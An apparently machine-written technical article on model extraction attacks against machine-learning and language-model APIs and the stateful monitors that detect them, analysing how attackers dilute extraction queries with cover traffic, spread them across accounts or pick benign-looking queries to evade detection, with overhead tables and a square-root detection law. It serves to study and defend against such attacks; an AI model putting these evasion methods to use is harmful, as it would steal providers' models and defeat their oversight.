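# How model extraction attacks imitate ordinary queries to pass stateful monitors, and what it costs them

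## Model extraction and the monitors that watch one account

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can query it but cannot see its parameters. The copier sends inputs to the original, called the victim model, and trains a copy, called the surrogate model, on the inputs and answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud platforms that sell predictions, usually for a fee per query, through an interface that hides the model's architecture and parameters. These platforms are exposed to extraction because they have to answer whoever pays. According to *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), owners object because a surrogate lets the copier stop paying for the original and prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Many of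 these examples also fool the victim.

A single extraction query usually looks harmless. For example, a photograph of a road sign is a reasonable thing to send to a road-sign classifier. Providers therefore have reason to judge an account by its history of queries, and a detector that does this is called a stateful monitor. It computes a statistic over the account's queries and raises an alarm when the result is too far from what benign traffic (the queries of ordinary users) produces. An adaptive attacker knows about the monitor and changes the queries to pass it. Researchers who test detectors have simulated attackers who mix in cover queries (ordinary-looking queries sent only to hide the others), add noise so that the distances between queries look natural, query with public data close to the victim's domain, or spread the queries thinly over time.

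### How an attacker makes a copy and measures it

Juuti and colleagues describe extraction as a loop. The attacker sends a set of seed inputs to the victim and stores the answers, then picks a network architecture and training settings for the surrogate and trains it on these inputs and answers. The attacker sends most of the queries in the rounds that follow. In each round, the attacker makes new inputs, often using the partly trained surrogate to work out which ones would be informative, sends them to the victim, adds the answers to the training set and trains again. In one experiment on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the attacker started with 100 seed images and doubled the set in each of ten rounds, for a total of 102,400 queries.

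Two numbers measure the result. Write $V(x)$ for the victim's label on input $x$, $S(x)$ for the surrogate's label and $y$ for the true one. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, define

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[S(x) = y], \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr[S(x) = V(x)],$$

with $x$ drawn from the victim's own domain. (They call agreement "fidelity".) Someone who wants a cheap replacement cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to prepare adversarial examples cares more about agreement, because a surrogate that repeats the victim's mistakes is a better stand-in than one that corrects them. The two usually sit close together. In one run on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a victim with 76.38% accuracy yielded a surrogate with 60.36% accuracy and 64.90% agreement, so the surrogate must have picked up some of the victim's errors along with its correct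 answers.

The choice of test inputs can completely change how successful an extraction attack appears. Juuti and colleagues measured agreement between the copy and the original model on held-out images of the kind the model was built to classify, and on images made of random pixels. Agreement on random pixels matters little to anyone who wants to use the copy. An attack built entirely on artificial inputs did best on the random pixels, yet after 102,400 queries it scored only 6.3% agreement on real digits. The score averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

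Published results disagree on how much more an attacker learns from full class probabilities than from the top label alone. Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on real digits and road signs and found that full probabilities added at most three percentage points of agreement with the victim. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found much larger gaps with 50,000 queries: 81.36% against 67.98% in one attack on a CIFAR-10 victim, and 64.90% against 34.58% in one on CIFAR-100. The difference probably comes from the kind of queries. When the attacker sends a clear picture of a "7" to a digit classifier, the top label carries nearly all the information. The larger gaps come from attacks that send pictures of things outside the victim's classes. No label is right for these pictures, so most of the information is in how the victim spreads probability over the classes.

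### Where the queries come from

The literature mostly assumes that the attacker has little or no data like the victim's, since an attacker with plenty of it would have less need of the victim. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) sort the substitute inputs that attackers use into three classes.

An attacker who uses random synthetic inputs needs no data and draws every pixel from a uniform distribution. A refined version of the attack also adds points close to the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the surrogate's predicted class changes.

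Perturbed inputs start from a few natural samples. The attacker takes a sample $x$ to which the victim gave label $c$ and moves it along the gradient of the surrogate's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(S(x), c)\big).$$

The attacker shifts every pixel by the same amount $\lambda$, up or down, whichever makes the surrogate less sure of $c$. The new image therefore lies nearer to a class boundary, where the victim's answer gives the attacker more information than it would in the middle of a class. In the standard version, $\lambda$ is a tenth of the pixel range. Juuti and colleagues noticed that repeated steps can produce new points that overlap old ones, and they proposed a variant that takes several small steps towards a randomly chosen other class. The fixed step size matters a good deal for detection, as explained below.

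An attacker using natural data from outside the domain takes real photographs from a large public collection such as ImageNet and has the victim label them. A road-sign classifier has to label even a picture of a dog as some road sign. With enough of these labels, the attacker can work out how the classifier divides up the space of images. Some attackers choose a collection that resembles the victim's domain, which is called public proxy data. The best-known attack that uses it is Knockoff Nets. The version that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested samples at random from the public set.

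The best source of queries for training a surrogate depends on the task. Pal and colleagues gave attackers 100,000 queries and no monitor. Against a classifier of photographed house numbers, the surrogates reached 50.71% accuracy from random pixels, 71.12% from perturbed images and 92.57% from ImageNet photographs. Against a classifier of clothing images, they reached 25.33% from random pixels, 84.66% from perturbed images and 81.10% from ImageNet photographs. The same team found that random pixels, the weakest source on both tasks, were the easiest to detect, and the out-of-domain photographs were the hardest.

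### Four monitors

Three of the monitors below date from 2018 to 2022, and their designers tested them on small image classifiers. They are only of historical interest for deployed systems, but most later work builds on them or uses them for comparison. The fourth dates from June 2026 and applies to text sent to language models.

PRADA, the monitor of Juuti and colleagues, takes as input each query and the class the victim assigns to it. For each new image, it computes the Euclidean distance to the nearest earlier query of the same predicted class. Keeping every past query would take too much memory, so PRADA stores a pruned set per class and adds a query only if its smallest distance exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is the mean minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances already recorded for the set. PRADA adds the distance to a list $D$ whether or not the query joins the set.

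The idea behind the statistic is geometric. Distances between random points in a bounded space follow a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary queries to do roughly the same. An attacker who perturbs images by a fixed step $\lambda$ produces many queries at nearly the same distance from their parents, and the histogram of $D$ grows a spike. Once $D$ holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic on the $n$ that remain:

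$$W = \frac{\big(a_1 d_{(1)} + a_2 d_{(2)} + \dots + a_n d_{(n)}\big)^2}{(d_1 - \bar{d})^2 + (d_2 - \bar{d})^2 + \dots + (d_n - \bar{d})^2}.$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the distances, $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest, $\bar{d}$ is their mean, and the $a_i$ are constants derived from the expected values of sorted draws from a normal distribution. $W$ is the squared correlation between the sorted distances and those constants. It lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more normal the distances look. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$.

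PRADA reruns the test after every query on a list that only grows, so in effect it tests the account's whole history. With $\delta = 0.96$ on digits, it detected the standard perturbation attack after 120 queries. The first 100 were natural seeds, so detection took only 20 synthetic images.

VarDetect, by Pal and colleagues, checks whether an account's queries, taken together, look like the victim's training data, rather than measuring distances between the queries. Raw pixels are a poor space for that comparison, so VarDetect first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short latent vector and then rebuilds the input from it. The autoencoder trains on the victim's own data and on artificial outliers made by blending those data with random noise, but not on attack data. An extra term in the loss pushes the victim's data towards the origin of the 32-dimensional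 latent space and the outliers towards the point whose coordinates are all 5.

At run time VarDetect keeps an account's latest 100 queries in a queue, drops the oldest when a new one arrives, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the queue's latent vectors and those of the training data. For two sets $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B) = \left\| \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \phi(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \phi(b) \right\|.$$

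The function $\phi$ maps each point to so many features that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. VarDetect doesn't have to compute $\phi$, because the squared norm depends only on products $\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')$, which a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two points, gives directly. It uses a sum of Gaussian kernels, $\sum_q \exp(-\|z-z'\|^2 / 2\sigma_q^2)$, with widths $\sigma_q$ from 1 to 20, and saves time by averaging over 100 random subsamples of 20 points from each set. An MMD above the threshold raises an alarm.

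The provider chooses the alarm threshold. At 0.5, Pal and colleagues' monitor raised alarms for all three sources of attack queries on all three datasets. It raised none for two kinds of benign stream, one of images like the training data and one of similar images from classes the victim model had never seen. At 0.25, benign images from the unseen classes set off false alarms on two of the three datasets.

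**HODA**, by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how hard each query is for the classifier. During training, a classifier settles on its final label for some inputs in the first few passes over the data, while its label for others keeps changing until the end. The inputs that settle early are easy, and they tend to lie where the training data are dense. The provider saves 5 or 11 copies of the victim model at intervals over 100 training passes and runs each incoming query through all of them. The query's hardness is the position, counting from 0, of the first copy from which the predicted label no longer changes, whether or not that label is correct. If five copies answer cat, dog, dog, dog, dog, the hardness is 1, and five identical answers give 0.

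Hardness depends on the victim as much as on the image. The CIFAR-10 test images are mostly easy for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and few of them are easy for one trained on CIFAR-100. Attack queries likewise contain few easy inputs. HODA therefore builds a histogram $H_u$ of the account's hardness values, by default over 100 queries, and compares it with an average histogram $H_n$ for normal inputs by Pearson distance:

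$$\mathrm{PD}(H_u, H_n) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_u, H_n)}{\sigma_{H_u}\,\sigma_{H_n}}.$$

The distance runs from 0, when the two histograms have the same shape, to 2, when one rises exactly where the other falls. HODA flags the account when the distance exceeds the threshold. It stores only 5 or 11 integers per account, but it must compute 5 or 11 predictions from the saved copies for each query. In a comparison over 500 queries, PRADA stored 471 images and VarDetect stored 500 latent vectors.

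**The text-window test.** None of the three carries over to language models without changes, and for PRADA there is a measurement. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran its original procedure on streams of text queries, it raised alarms on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, which is no better than tossing a coin. Their own monitor returns to the MMD, this time on text. A small, publicly available sentence encoder turns each query into a vector, and the monitor collects 1,500 queries into a window. The window may hold one account's queries or the pooled traffic of many; the computation is the same. For a window $X$ of $m$ vectors and a benign batch $Y$ of $n$ vectors, with kernel $k$,

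$$\mathrm{MMD}_u^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

This is the square of VarDetect's quantity, written out as the average similarity within the window plus the average similarity within the benign batch, minus twice the average similarity between them. Leaving out each point's similarity to itself removes a bias, but the estimate can then dip slightly below zero. The window's score is the average of this estimate over 20 randomly drawn benign batches of the same size. A threshold set for one monitor does not carry over to the other, because one uses the norm and the other its square, in different spaces and against different references. VarDetect compares an account with the victim's training data. Liu and colleagues compare it with past benign traffic, which suits a language model better because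 its users do not send it samples of its training set.

### Windows, thresholds and error rates

Each monitor needs a window, which is the number of queries (or the stretch of time) over which it computes its statistic, and a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attack streams or windows that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign ones that do. Liu and colleagues state the designer's problem formally. Let $P_b$ be the distribution of benign queries, $P_a$ that of extraction queries, and $\rho$ the attack share, the fraction of the stream that serves extraction. The aim is to maximise

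$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{window} \sim (1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a]$$

while keeping $\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{window} \sim P_b]$ below a chosen level $\alpha$. Only the constraint is within the provider's power to check in advance, since it involves no attack data. All four designs can accordingly set their thresholds from benign inputs alone, but they do it differently and count errors in different units.

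| Monitor | Window | Threshold | What counts as one false positive | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | whole history, once it has more than 100 distances | highest $W$ that gives no alarm on benign streams | a chunk of 50 queries with at least one alarm | 0.0% at 0.96 (digits) and at 0.87 (road signs) |
| VarDetect | latest 100 queries | the provider's choice | a benign stream that crosses the threshold | none; alarm or no alarm per stream |
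| HODA (11 copies) | 100 queries | largest distance among 40,000 benign sequences | one simulated user's sequence | 0.02% |
| Text-window MMD | 1,500 queries | 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between benign batches | one window | 0.3% |

A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5% false positives, but the rate in the last row is 0.3%. The likely reason is that each of the 1,000 calibration scores compares one benign batch with one other, while a live window's score is the average of 20 comparisons. Averaging narrows the spread, which makes the default threshold much stricter for live windows than "95th percentile" suggests. In a side experiment by Liu and colleagues that used one comparison per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%, which fits this explanation.

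False alarms also accumulate across windows. An account that sends 150,000 queries fills 100 windows of 1,500. With a 0.3% false alarm rate per window, an innocent customer who sends that many queries would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the windows were independent. A large provider has many such customers, so designers are reluctant to loosen the threshold to make the monitor more sensitive.

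The low false-positive rates hold only for benign traffic that resembles the calibration sample. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated customers who sent a CIFAR-10 victim model pictures of the right objects from a different collection, and HODA's false-positive rate rose to 5.27%. They found that a higher threshold would bring it back to almost zero, with almost no loss against the attacks they had tested. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs the same road sign 30 times as it approaches. Those images lie close to each other and far from the next sign's, so the distances do not follow a normal distribution, and a threshold of 0.94, which works for other road-sign traffic, produces many false alarms. Real customers vary more than test sets do, so a provider has to tolerate some unusual traffic, and an attacker who imitates ordinary queries tries to exploit that tolerance.

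### What an adaptive attacker may know or hold

Authors who test their monitors against adaptive attackers grant them quite different powers, and results mean little without knowing which.

The least demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the monitor's method. One attacker simulated by Pal and colleagues knows that VarDetect keeps a queue of recent queries and plans the order of its own queries around that queue. Such an attacker needs no secret information, only some benign inputs to put into the queue.

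Juuti and colleagues go further and assume an attacker who knows the whole PRADA algorithm and the value of its threshold $\delta$. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Their attacker can compute $W$ for any planned stream of queries and see whether it would pass.

In another test by Pal and colleagues, the attacker has VarDetect's trained encoder and knows the points in latent space to which it maps normal data and outliers. The attacker can then compute which pixel changes would move any image towards the normal region. Equivalent access to HODA would require the copies of the victim model saved during training, and an attacker who had those would have little left to steal. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker cannot compute a query's hardness. The text-window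 test, by contrast, uses a publicly available encoder, so the provider can keep secret only the benign reference traffic and the threshold derived from it.

Finally, attackers differ in their access to natural samples. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues distinguish an attacker with no inputs from the victim's domain from one who has 1,000 of them and can repeat them when they run out. The distinction matters because natural samples make a query stream look ordinary, and the victim's answers to them also train the surrogate. Even an attacker who knows PRADA's threshold, and can work out which distances would bring $W$ back up, still has to find or make images that lie at those distances from the stored ones and that the victim classifies correctly.

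## Mixing ordinary queries into the stream

A stateful monitor compares an account's queries with those of ordinary users, so the most obvious way to evade it is to send mostly ordinary queries. The attacker picks an attack share, say 10%, and fills the other 90% of the stream with cover queries. This moves the monitor's statistic back towards its benign value, but the attacker pays for ten queries to send one attack query. If the cover queries don't help train the surrogate, the overhead (total queries divided by useful queries) is one over the attack share. The largest share that escapes detection depends on the monitor, especially on how many queries it judges together.

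### Why dilution works, and what a longer window does about it

For a monitor that uses the MMD, a few lines of algebra give the effect of cover queries. Write $\mu_b$ for the average of the feature vector $\phi$ over benign queries and $\mu_a$ for its average over attack queries. The average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so a stream with attack share $\rho$ has the average $(1-\rho)\mu_b + \rho\mu_a$. Its distance from benign traffic is

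$$\big\|(1-\rho)\mu_b + \rho\mu_a - \mu_b\big\| = \rho\,\|\mu_a - \mu_b\| = \rho\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the MMD between pure attack traffic and benign traffic. If a tenth of the stream serves extraction, the stream lies a tenth as far from benign traffic as an undiluted attack would. The text-window monitor of Liu and colleagues uses the squared distance, which falls to a hundredth.

The monitor has to pick this signal out of sampling noise. The average of $n$ independent benign queries misses $\mu_b$ by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and squaring turns this into $1/n$. The estimator in the text-window test centres on zero for benign windows but still scatters around zero by an amount of order $1/n$. A threshold with a fixed false-positive rate therefore sits at about $c/n$, where $c$ depends on the kernel and on the chosen rate. An alarm becomes likely when the signal exceeds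 the threshold:

$$\rho^2\Delta^2 > \frac{c}{n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > \rho^* = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}.$$

The attack queries add scatter, but at shares near $\rho^*$ it is also of order $1/n$, so the form of the rule doesn't change. Quadrupling the window halves the smallest share the monitor can detect. The number of attack queries that can go undetected in a window, $n\rho^*$, still grows with $\sqrt{n}$, which is why the limit on hidden extraction is called a square-root law.

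Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five pairs of attack and benign query sources. Whether the monitor detects the attack should depend on $n\rho^2$, since the signal exceeds the threshold when $n\rho^2 > c/\Delta^2$.

| Window $n$ | Attack share $\rho$ | Attack queries in the window | $n\rho^2$ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
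| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 6.25 | close to 100% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

At a 5% share, the 100-query window caught essentially nothing. Its 1.2% detection rate is within the range of the monitor's false-positive rates across window sizes (0.0% to 1.2%). The number of attack queries alone can't explain the results, because 25 in a short window were easier to detect than 75 in a long one. The product $n\rho^2$ orders the rows much better, with only the last two out of order. Averages over five pairs are too coarse to establish the exponent, but they are consistent with the rule.

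The derivation assumes perfect cover, meaning that the attacker draws cover queries from exactly the distribution that the monitor treats as benign. If the cover queries come from some other distribution with average $\mu_c$, the deviation becomes

$$(1-\rho)(\mu_c - \mu_b) + \rho(\mu_a - \mu_b).$$

When attack queries make up 5% of the stream, any mismatch between the cover queries and ordinary traffic has 19 times the weight of the attack queries' own mismatch. Diluting the attack further with poor cover therefore only replaces the signal from the attack queries with one from the cover. This matters for attackers who have few samples resembling the victim's data, as the extraction literature usually assumes.

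### Tests against monitors of classifiers

Researchers have measured the overhead of cover queries since 2017, at first on models now of only historical interest. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) defended decision trees, which classify an input through a series of comparisons on its features that ends at a leaf. The extraction attack they used finds the borders of each leaf by binary search, so many of its queries land very close to a border. Their monitor draws a narrow strip along every border, computes for each leaf the fraction of queries that fell into the strip, and averages these fractions over the leaves. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.3. On five small public datasets, the average for honest users never exceeded 0.2.

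Quiring and colleagues then let the attacker send 40 cover queries with random feature values for every attack query. The monitor averages the fraction of suspicious queries over leaves, so a cover query lowers the fraction only in the leaf where it lands. Random values presumably land mostly in the large leaves, so the small ones keep a high fraction. The average could therefore stay high even if every attack query fell into a strip and no cover query did, which would make only one query in 41, or 2.4%, suspicious overall. The attacker recovered the whole tree only on the smallest dataset, where the tree had fewer than five leaves on average. On the other four datasets, the monitor blocked the attack after the attacker had recovered between 8% and 48% of the leaves.

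The paper's figure of about half of the leaves fits only two of the five datasets. On two others, College and Wine Quality, the cover queries did not help. The reported totals imply that about 220 attack queries on College and about 910 on Wine Quality got through before the alarm, compared with 244 and 978 without cover queries.

Better cover queries helped the attack much more than additional ones did. When the attacker knew half of the training data and used it as cover, the attack recovered 32% to 100% of the leaves on the four larger datasets with five cover queries per attack query, compared with 8% to 48% with forty random ones. The overhead fell from 41 to 6 total queries per attack query, as the formula for imperfect cover suggests.

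PRADA poses a different problem for the attacker, because its statistic measures the shape of a histogram of distances. Cover queries have to fill in the histogram around the spike that the attack produces. Juuti and colleagues point out that the victim must assign each cover query to a chosen class, and that the query must lie at a chosen distance from the stored images of that class. They estimated how many cover queries an attacker who knows the threshold would need by adding suitable distances directly to PRADA's list, without making any images. Hiding 1,600 queries of the standard perturbation attack on digits took 14,274 cover queries, an overhead of 9.9 (total queries divided by attack queries). A variant that steps towards randomly chosen classes needed only 4,764, an overhead of 4.0. The highest overhead was 11.0, for an attack that starts from random pixels, where hiding 10,000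 queries to the road-sign classifier took 99,990 cover queries.

Juuti and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, since an attacker would have to find real images at those distances. They tried four methods based on random noise or on natural images with noise added, and PRADA caught all four. Their estimate shows that some stream of distances would pass, but not that anyone can produce it. Because its threshold is fixed, however, PRADA loses the advantage of a long query history. For a constant mixture of attack and cover queries, more data make the statistic $W$ steadier but do not push it towards an alarm, so the attacker's overhead need not rise as the account ages.

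To test VarDetect, Pal and colleagues simulated an attacker who hides attack queries among real benign images by alternating blocks of each, for example 15 attack queries and then 85 benign ones. With that mix, VarDetect's 100-query queue always contains exactly 15 attack queries. At an alarm threshold of 0.25, the monitor caught streams with 15% attack queries for all three attack types on all three datasets, except when the attacker sent ImageNet photographs to the road-sign classifier. It caught those streams only when attack queries made up 25%. On the clothing dataset, streams with 5% attack queries raised no alarm.

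From these results, Pal and colleagues conclude that VarDetect raises the attacker's overhead by a factor of 4 to 6.67. Those factors correspond to streams with 25% and 15% attack queries, which the monitor caught, so an attacker who wants to pass has to use a smaller share. On the clothing dataset, the overhead needed to pass lies somewhere between 6.67, where the stream was caught, and 20, where it passed. The road-sign dataset is the exception, since a stream passed there at 6.67.

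The paper also gives two thresholds for this experiment, 0.25 in the main text and 0.5 in the appendix. The difference matters because only the lower threshold set off false alarms on benign images. We can roughly check which is right with the mixture rule. On the clothing dataset, all three undiluted attacks had an MMD between 1.5 and 2.5, so a stream with 15% attack queries should have an MMD of about 0.23 to 0.38, and one with 5% about 0.08 to 0.13. A threshold of 0.25 would catch most streams at 15% and miss those at 5%, roughly as Pal and colleagues report. A threshold of 0.5 would miss them all, so the main text's figure is more plausible.

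The same calculation underestimates VarDetect on the house-number dataset, where it predicts that ImageNet photographs would pass at 15%. The likely reason is that VarDetect estimates the MMD from subsamples of 20 and doesn't correct for the bias this causes. Even a benign stream then scores above zero, so an attack has to add less to exceed the detection threshold.

HODA's statistic thins out in much the same way. If the account's histogram of hardness values is a mixture $(1-\rho)H_n + \rho H_a$ of the normal histogram and the attack's, then for small shares its Pearson distance from $H_n$ is approximately

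$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\perp^2}{\sigma_{H_n}^2},$$

where $\sigma_\perp$ is the standard deviation of the part of $H_a$ that has no correlation with $H_n$. This too falls with the square of the share. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested HODA with streams in which up to 90% of the queries were natural images of the kind the victim was trained on. The images came from the attacker's pool of 1,000, with repeats.

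A stream that is 90% natural images would have an overhead of about 8.3 if the attacker had only 1,000 different ones. In 50,000 queries, the attacker would send 5,000 attack queries and 45,000 natural ones. Each natural image helps train the surrogate only the first time it is sent, so 6,000 queries would be useful. If the natural images didn't help at all, the overhead would be 10. Each natural image would appear 45 times. HODA stores only a histogram, so it can't distinguish a repeated image from a new one, but a simple check for exact duplicates would detect the repetition immediately.

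Figures for two other detectors of the same generation are similar, though one is measured in accounts instead of queries. Against FDINet, a 2023 detector that measures how far a query's internal features lie from those of the training data, cover queries added 252% to 581% to the attacker's total, an overhead of 3.5 to 6.8. SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of similar queries within an account. According to Liu and colleagues, attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. This number can't be converted to overhead, because an attacker could spread queries over more accounts without sending any cover queries.

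### Cover queries in text traffic

The most systematic test of dilution so far is by Liu and colleagues (2026), on text. They built fourteen pairs, each matching the queries of a published extraction attack with ordinary queries for the same kind of task. One pair matches machine-written medical questions with medical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In another, the attack wraps questions from a reading-comprehension set in a fixed template, and the benign queries are the plain questions. Four pairs match an attack that selects queries from Wikipedia text with the inputs of four text classifiers. The last eight use an older attack on small language models, which sends either strings of random words or Wikipedia sentences, and match each kind of query with the inputs of four tasks.

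For each pair, Liu and colleagues used 80% of the benign queries as the monitor's reference and put the other 20% in the test windows. A mixed window of 1,500 queries with a 5% attack share holds 75 attack queries and 1,425 benign ones. They tested 50 windows per share and pair with each of three random seeds, for a total of 2,100 windows per share. The monitor caught every window with an attack share of 25% or more, 93.7% of windows at 10%, and 59.0% at 5%.

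The 59.0% is an average over attacks that the monitor nearly always caught and attacks that it nearly always missed. At a 5% share, it caught the template attack every time, but it caught only 4.0% of the windows that mixed Wikipedia sentences with reading-comprehension questions, and 4.0% again on a second question-answering task. In the derivation, these attacks differ in $\Delta$. A fixed template moves all attack queries in one direction, while a Wikipedia sentence lies close to the passages that honest users of such a service submit. The older attack has both a random-word version and a Wikipedia version on four tasks, and the random words were easier to detect on all four. An attacker can therefore get part of the protection that mixing gives by choosing attack queries that look benign. At a 10% share, the detection rate was above 99% for twelve of the fourteen pairs, but only 60.7%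 and 51.3% for the two question-answering pairs with Wikipedia sentences.

The provider can raise the detection rate at 5% somewhat. On the five pairs of the window-size test, which are somewhat easier than the full set, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile of benign scores raised the detection rate from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false-positive rate from 0.0% to 1.6%. The average detection rate over all fourteen pairs ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, depending on the sentence encoder.

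Liu and colleagues also adapted several older detectors to the same windows. One, which scores queries by their Mahalanobis distance from the centre of benign traffic, caught 70.5% of windows at a 5% share, more than the MMD did. But it also raised alarms on 14.2% of benign windows, which makes the extra sensitivity hard to use.

A per-window detection rate understates the risk to an attacker who needs many windows. An attacker who wants 5,000 useful answers, with attack queries making up 5% of the stream, must send 100,000 queries, or about 67 windows. Even at the worst pair's detection rate of 4.0%, the chance of at least one alarm is about 94% if the windows are independent. One alarm is weak evidence, because innocent customers who send that many queries sometimes trigger one too, but a provider that counts alarms over an account's lifetime can regain some of the detection power lost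 to dilution.

Two features of the set-up favour the attacker. First, the benign part of each mixed window comes from the same collection as the monitor's reference, so it matches the reference as closely as possible. An actual attacker would have to find or write queries that match the provider's traffic. Second, the window may pool the traffic of many accounts, so other customers' queries dilute the attack without the attacker having to send them. The overhead of 20 for a 5% attack share applies only when the provider monitors a single account.

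### The tests on one scale of overhead

The published tests report percentages of extra queries, dilution factors, cover queries per attack query and attack shares. The table converts all of these to overhead except SEAT's figure, which can't be converted.

| Monitor | Overhead | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Border strips in decision trees (Quiring and colleagues) | 41 | random cover; blocked early on four of five datasets |
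| The same, with half of the training data as cover | 6 | 32% to 100% of leaves recovered on the four larger datasets |
| PRADA (Juuti and colleagues) | 4.0 to 11.0 | lower bound for passing, from simulated distances |
| VarDetect (Pal and colleagues) | 4 to 6.7 | 25% and 15% shares; caught, with one exception at 15% |
| VarDetect, clothing dataset | 20 | 5% share; passed |
| HODA | up to 10 | largest share of natural images tested; lower if the images also train the surrogate |
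| FDINet | 3.5 to 6.8 | 252% to 581% extra queries |
| SEAT | (3.8 to 16) | extra accounts, not queries |
| Text-window MMD (Liu and colleagues) | 10 | 93.7% of windows caught |
| Text-window MMD | 20 | 59.0% of windows caught |

To pass the classifier monitors, the attacker had to multiply its queries by somewhere between 3.5 and 20, except for the decision trees, where poor cover failed even at a factor of 41. The text-window monitor still caught most windows at a factor of 20. Part of its lead should come from its window size. By the square-root rule, a monitor that judges 1,500 queries together can detect attack shares almost four times smaller than one that judges 100, other things being equal. But the tests use different data, and their false-positive rates are based on anything from one simulated stream per benign source to thousands of benign windows. The table also mixes factors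 that were enough to pass with factors that were not, so the order of the rows is weak evidence of which monitor is best.

### Padding in real chat logs

The derivation and the fourteen-pair test both assume that every benign window is a random draw from one fixed distribution, but real traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, measured how these changes affect several monitors. The test bed replays real conversations from WildChat and treats each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar designed the monitors on 56 weeks of logs, using the last 24 as test weeks, and then ran the final versions once on 17 later weeks that had played no part in the design.

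Khilar set the traffic-window test of Liu and colleagues to raise alarms in 1% of weeks with no attack, but it raised them in 11.6%. Changes in benign traffic between weeks also limit the detection of diluted attacks, as the mixture formula shows. Let $B$ be the distance between this week's benign traffic and the reference from earlier weeks. The threshold must be at least $B$ to avoid alarms in ordinary weeks, so an attack must add a distance of about $B$ or more to be detected, and the smallest detectable share can't fall much below $B/\Delta$. Once the window is long enough for sampling noise to drop below $B$, more queries don't improve detection.

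The limit is probably tighter for a single account, because its queries reflect only one customer's work. Liu and colleagues drew their benign windows from pooled collections, so their false-positive rate of 0.3% probably understates the rate for a monitor that watches accounts one at a time.

Khilar's simulated attacker controls 50 accounts and makes each as active as a typical user. Together they send about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 per account. With so few queries per account, the square-root rule implies that a monitor of single accounts has very little evidence of an attack, and the per-account tests caught at most 1% of the attacks. The monitors that did better look for groups of accounts whose queries deviate from benign traffic together. They turn each account's queries into a vector that records how its topics differ from those of the preceding four weeks, and compute the similarity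 between every two accounts. They then use the strongest common pattern in the resulting matrix to pick out a suspicious group, and score how tightly the group concentrates on a topic to decide whether to raise an alarm.

This two-scale detector, which compares concentration at a coarse and a fine scale, caught 85% of the attacks in one set of runs without cover queries. After Khilar padded every attacking account with natural prompts, the rate fell to between 21% and 24%. It fell because of the matrix's diagonal, which holds each account's similarity to itself and so measures how far that account deviates on its own. Padding shrinks an attacking account's deviation by the factor $\rho$, and an honest user with one strong interest can then dominate the pattern meant to identify the attackers.

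Padding shortens an account's deviation from $\mu_a - \mu_b$ to $\rho(\mu_a - \mu_b)$ but does not change its direction. Khilar therefore removed the diagonal, scaled every account's vector to the same length and subtracted the drift common to all accounts that week, so that the new matrix compares only the directions in which accounts deviate. In the development weeks, the new version of the detector caught 46% to 48% of padded attacks, while the old version caught 0% to 2% at thresholds set in the same way. In the 17 later weeks, the new version caught 50% to 96%, and the two other detectors of this family caught none.

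The recovery is only partial, probably because the average of 33 queries also varies by chance. The smaller the attack's contribution to an account's vector, the more this random variation affects the vector's direction.

These figures come from a setting that favours the monitor, because the attacker's 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each window. Among 100,000 accounts, they would be 0.05%. When the attacker held 2.5% of the accounts or fewer, Khilar found no detector that both kept its false-positive rate and caught the attacks. The monitor also responds to coordinated topics of any kind. When Khilar simulated honest groups running a standard set of mathematics questions from 3 or 10 accounts, the two-scale detector raised alarms in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for an extraction attack.

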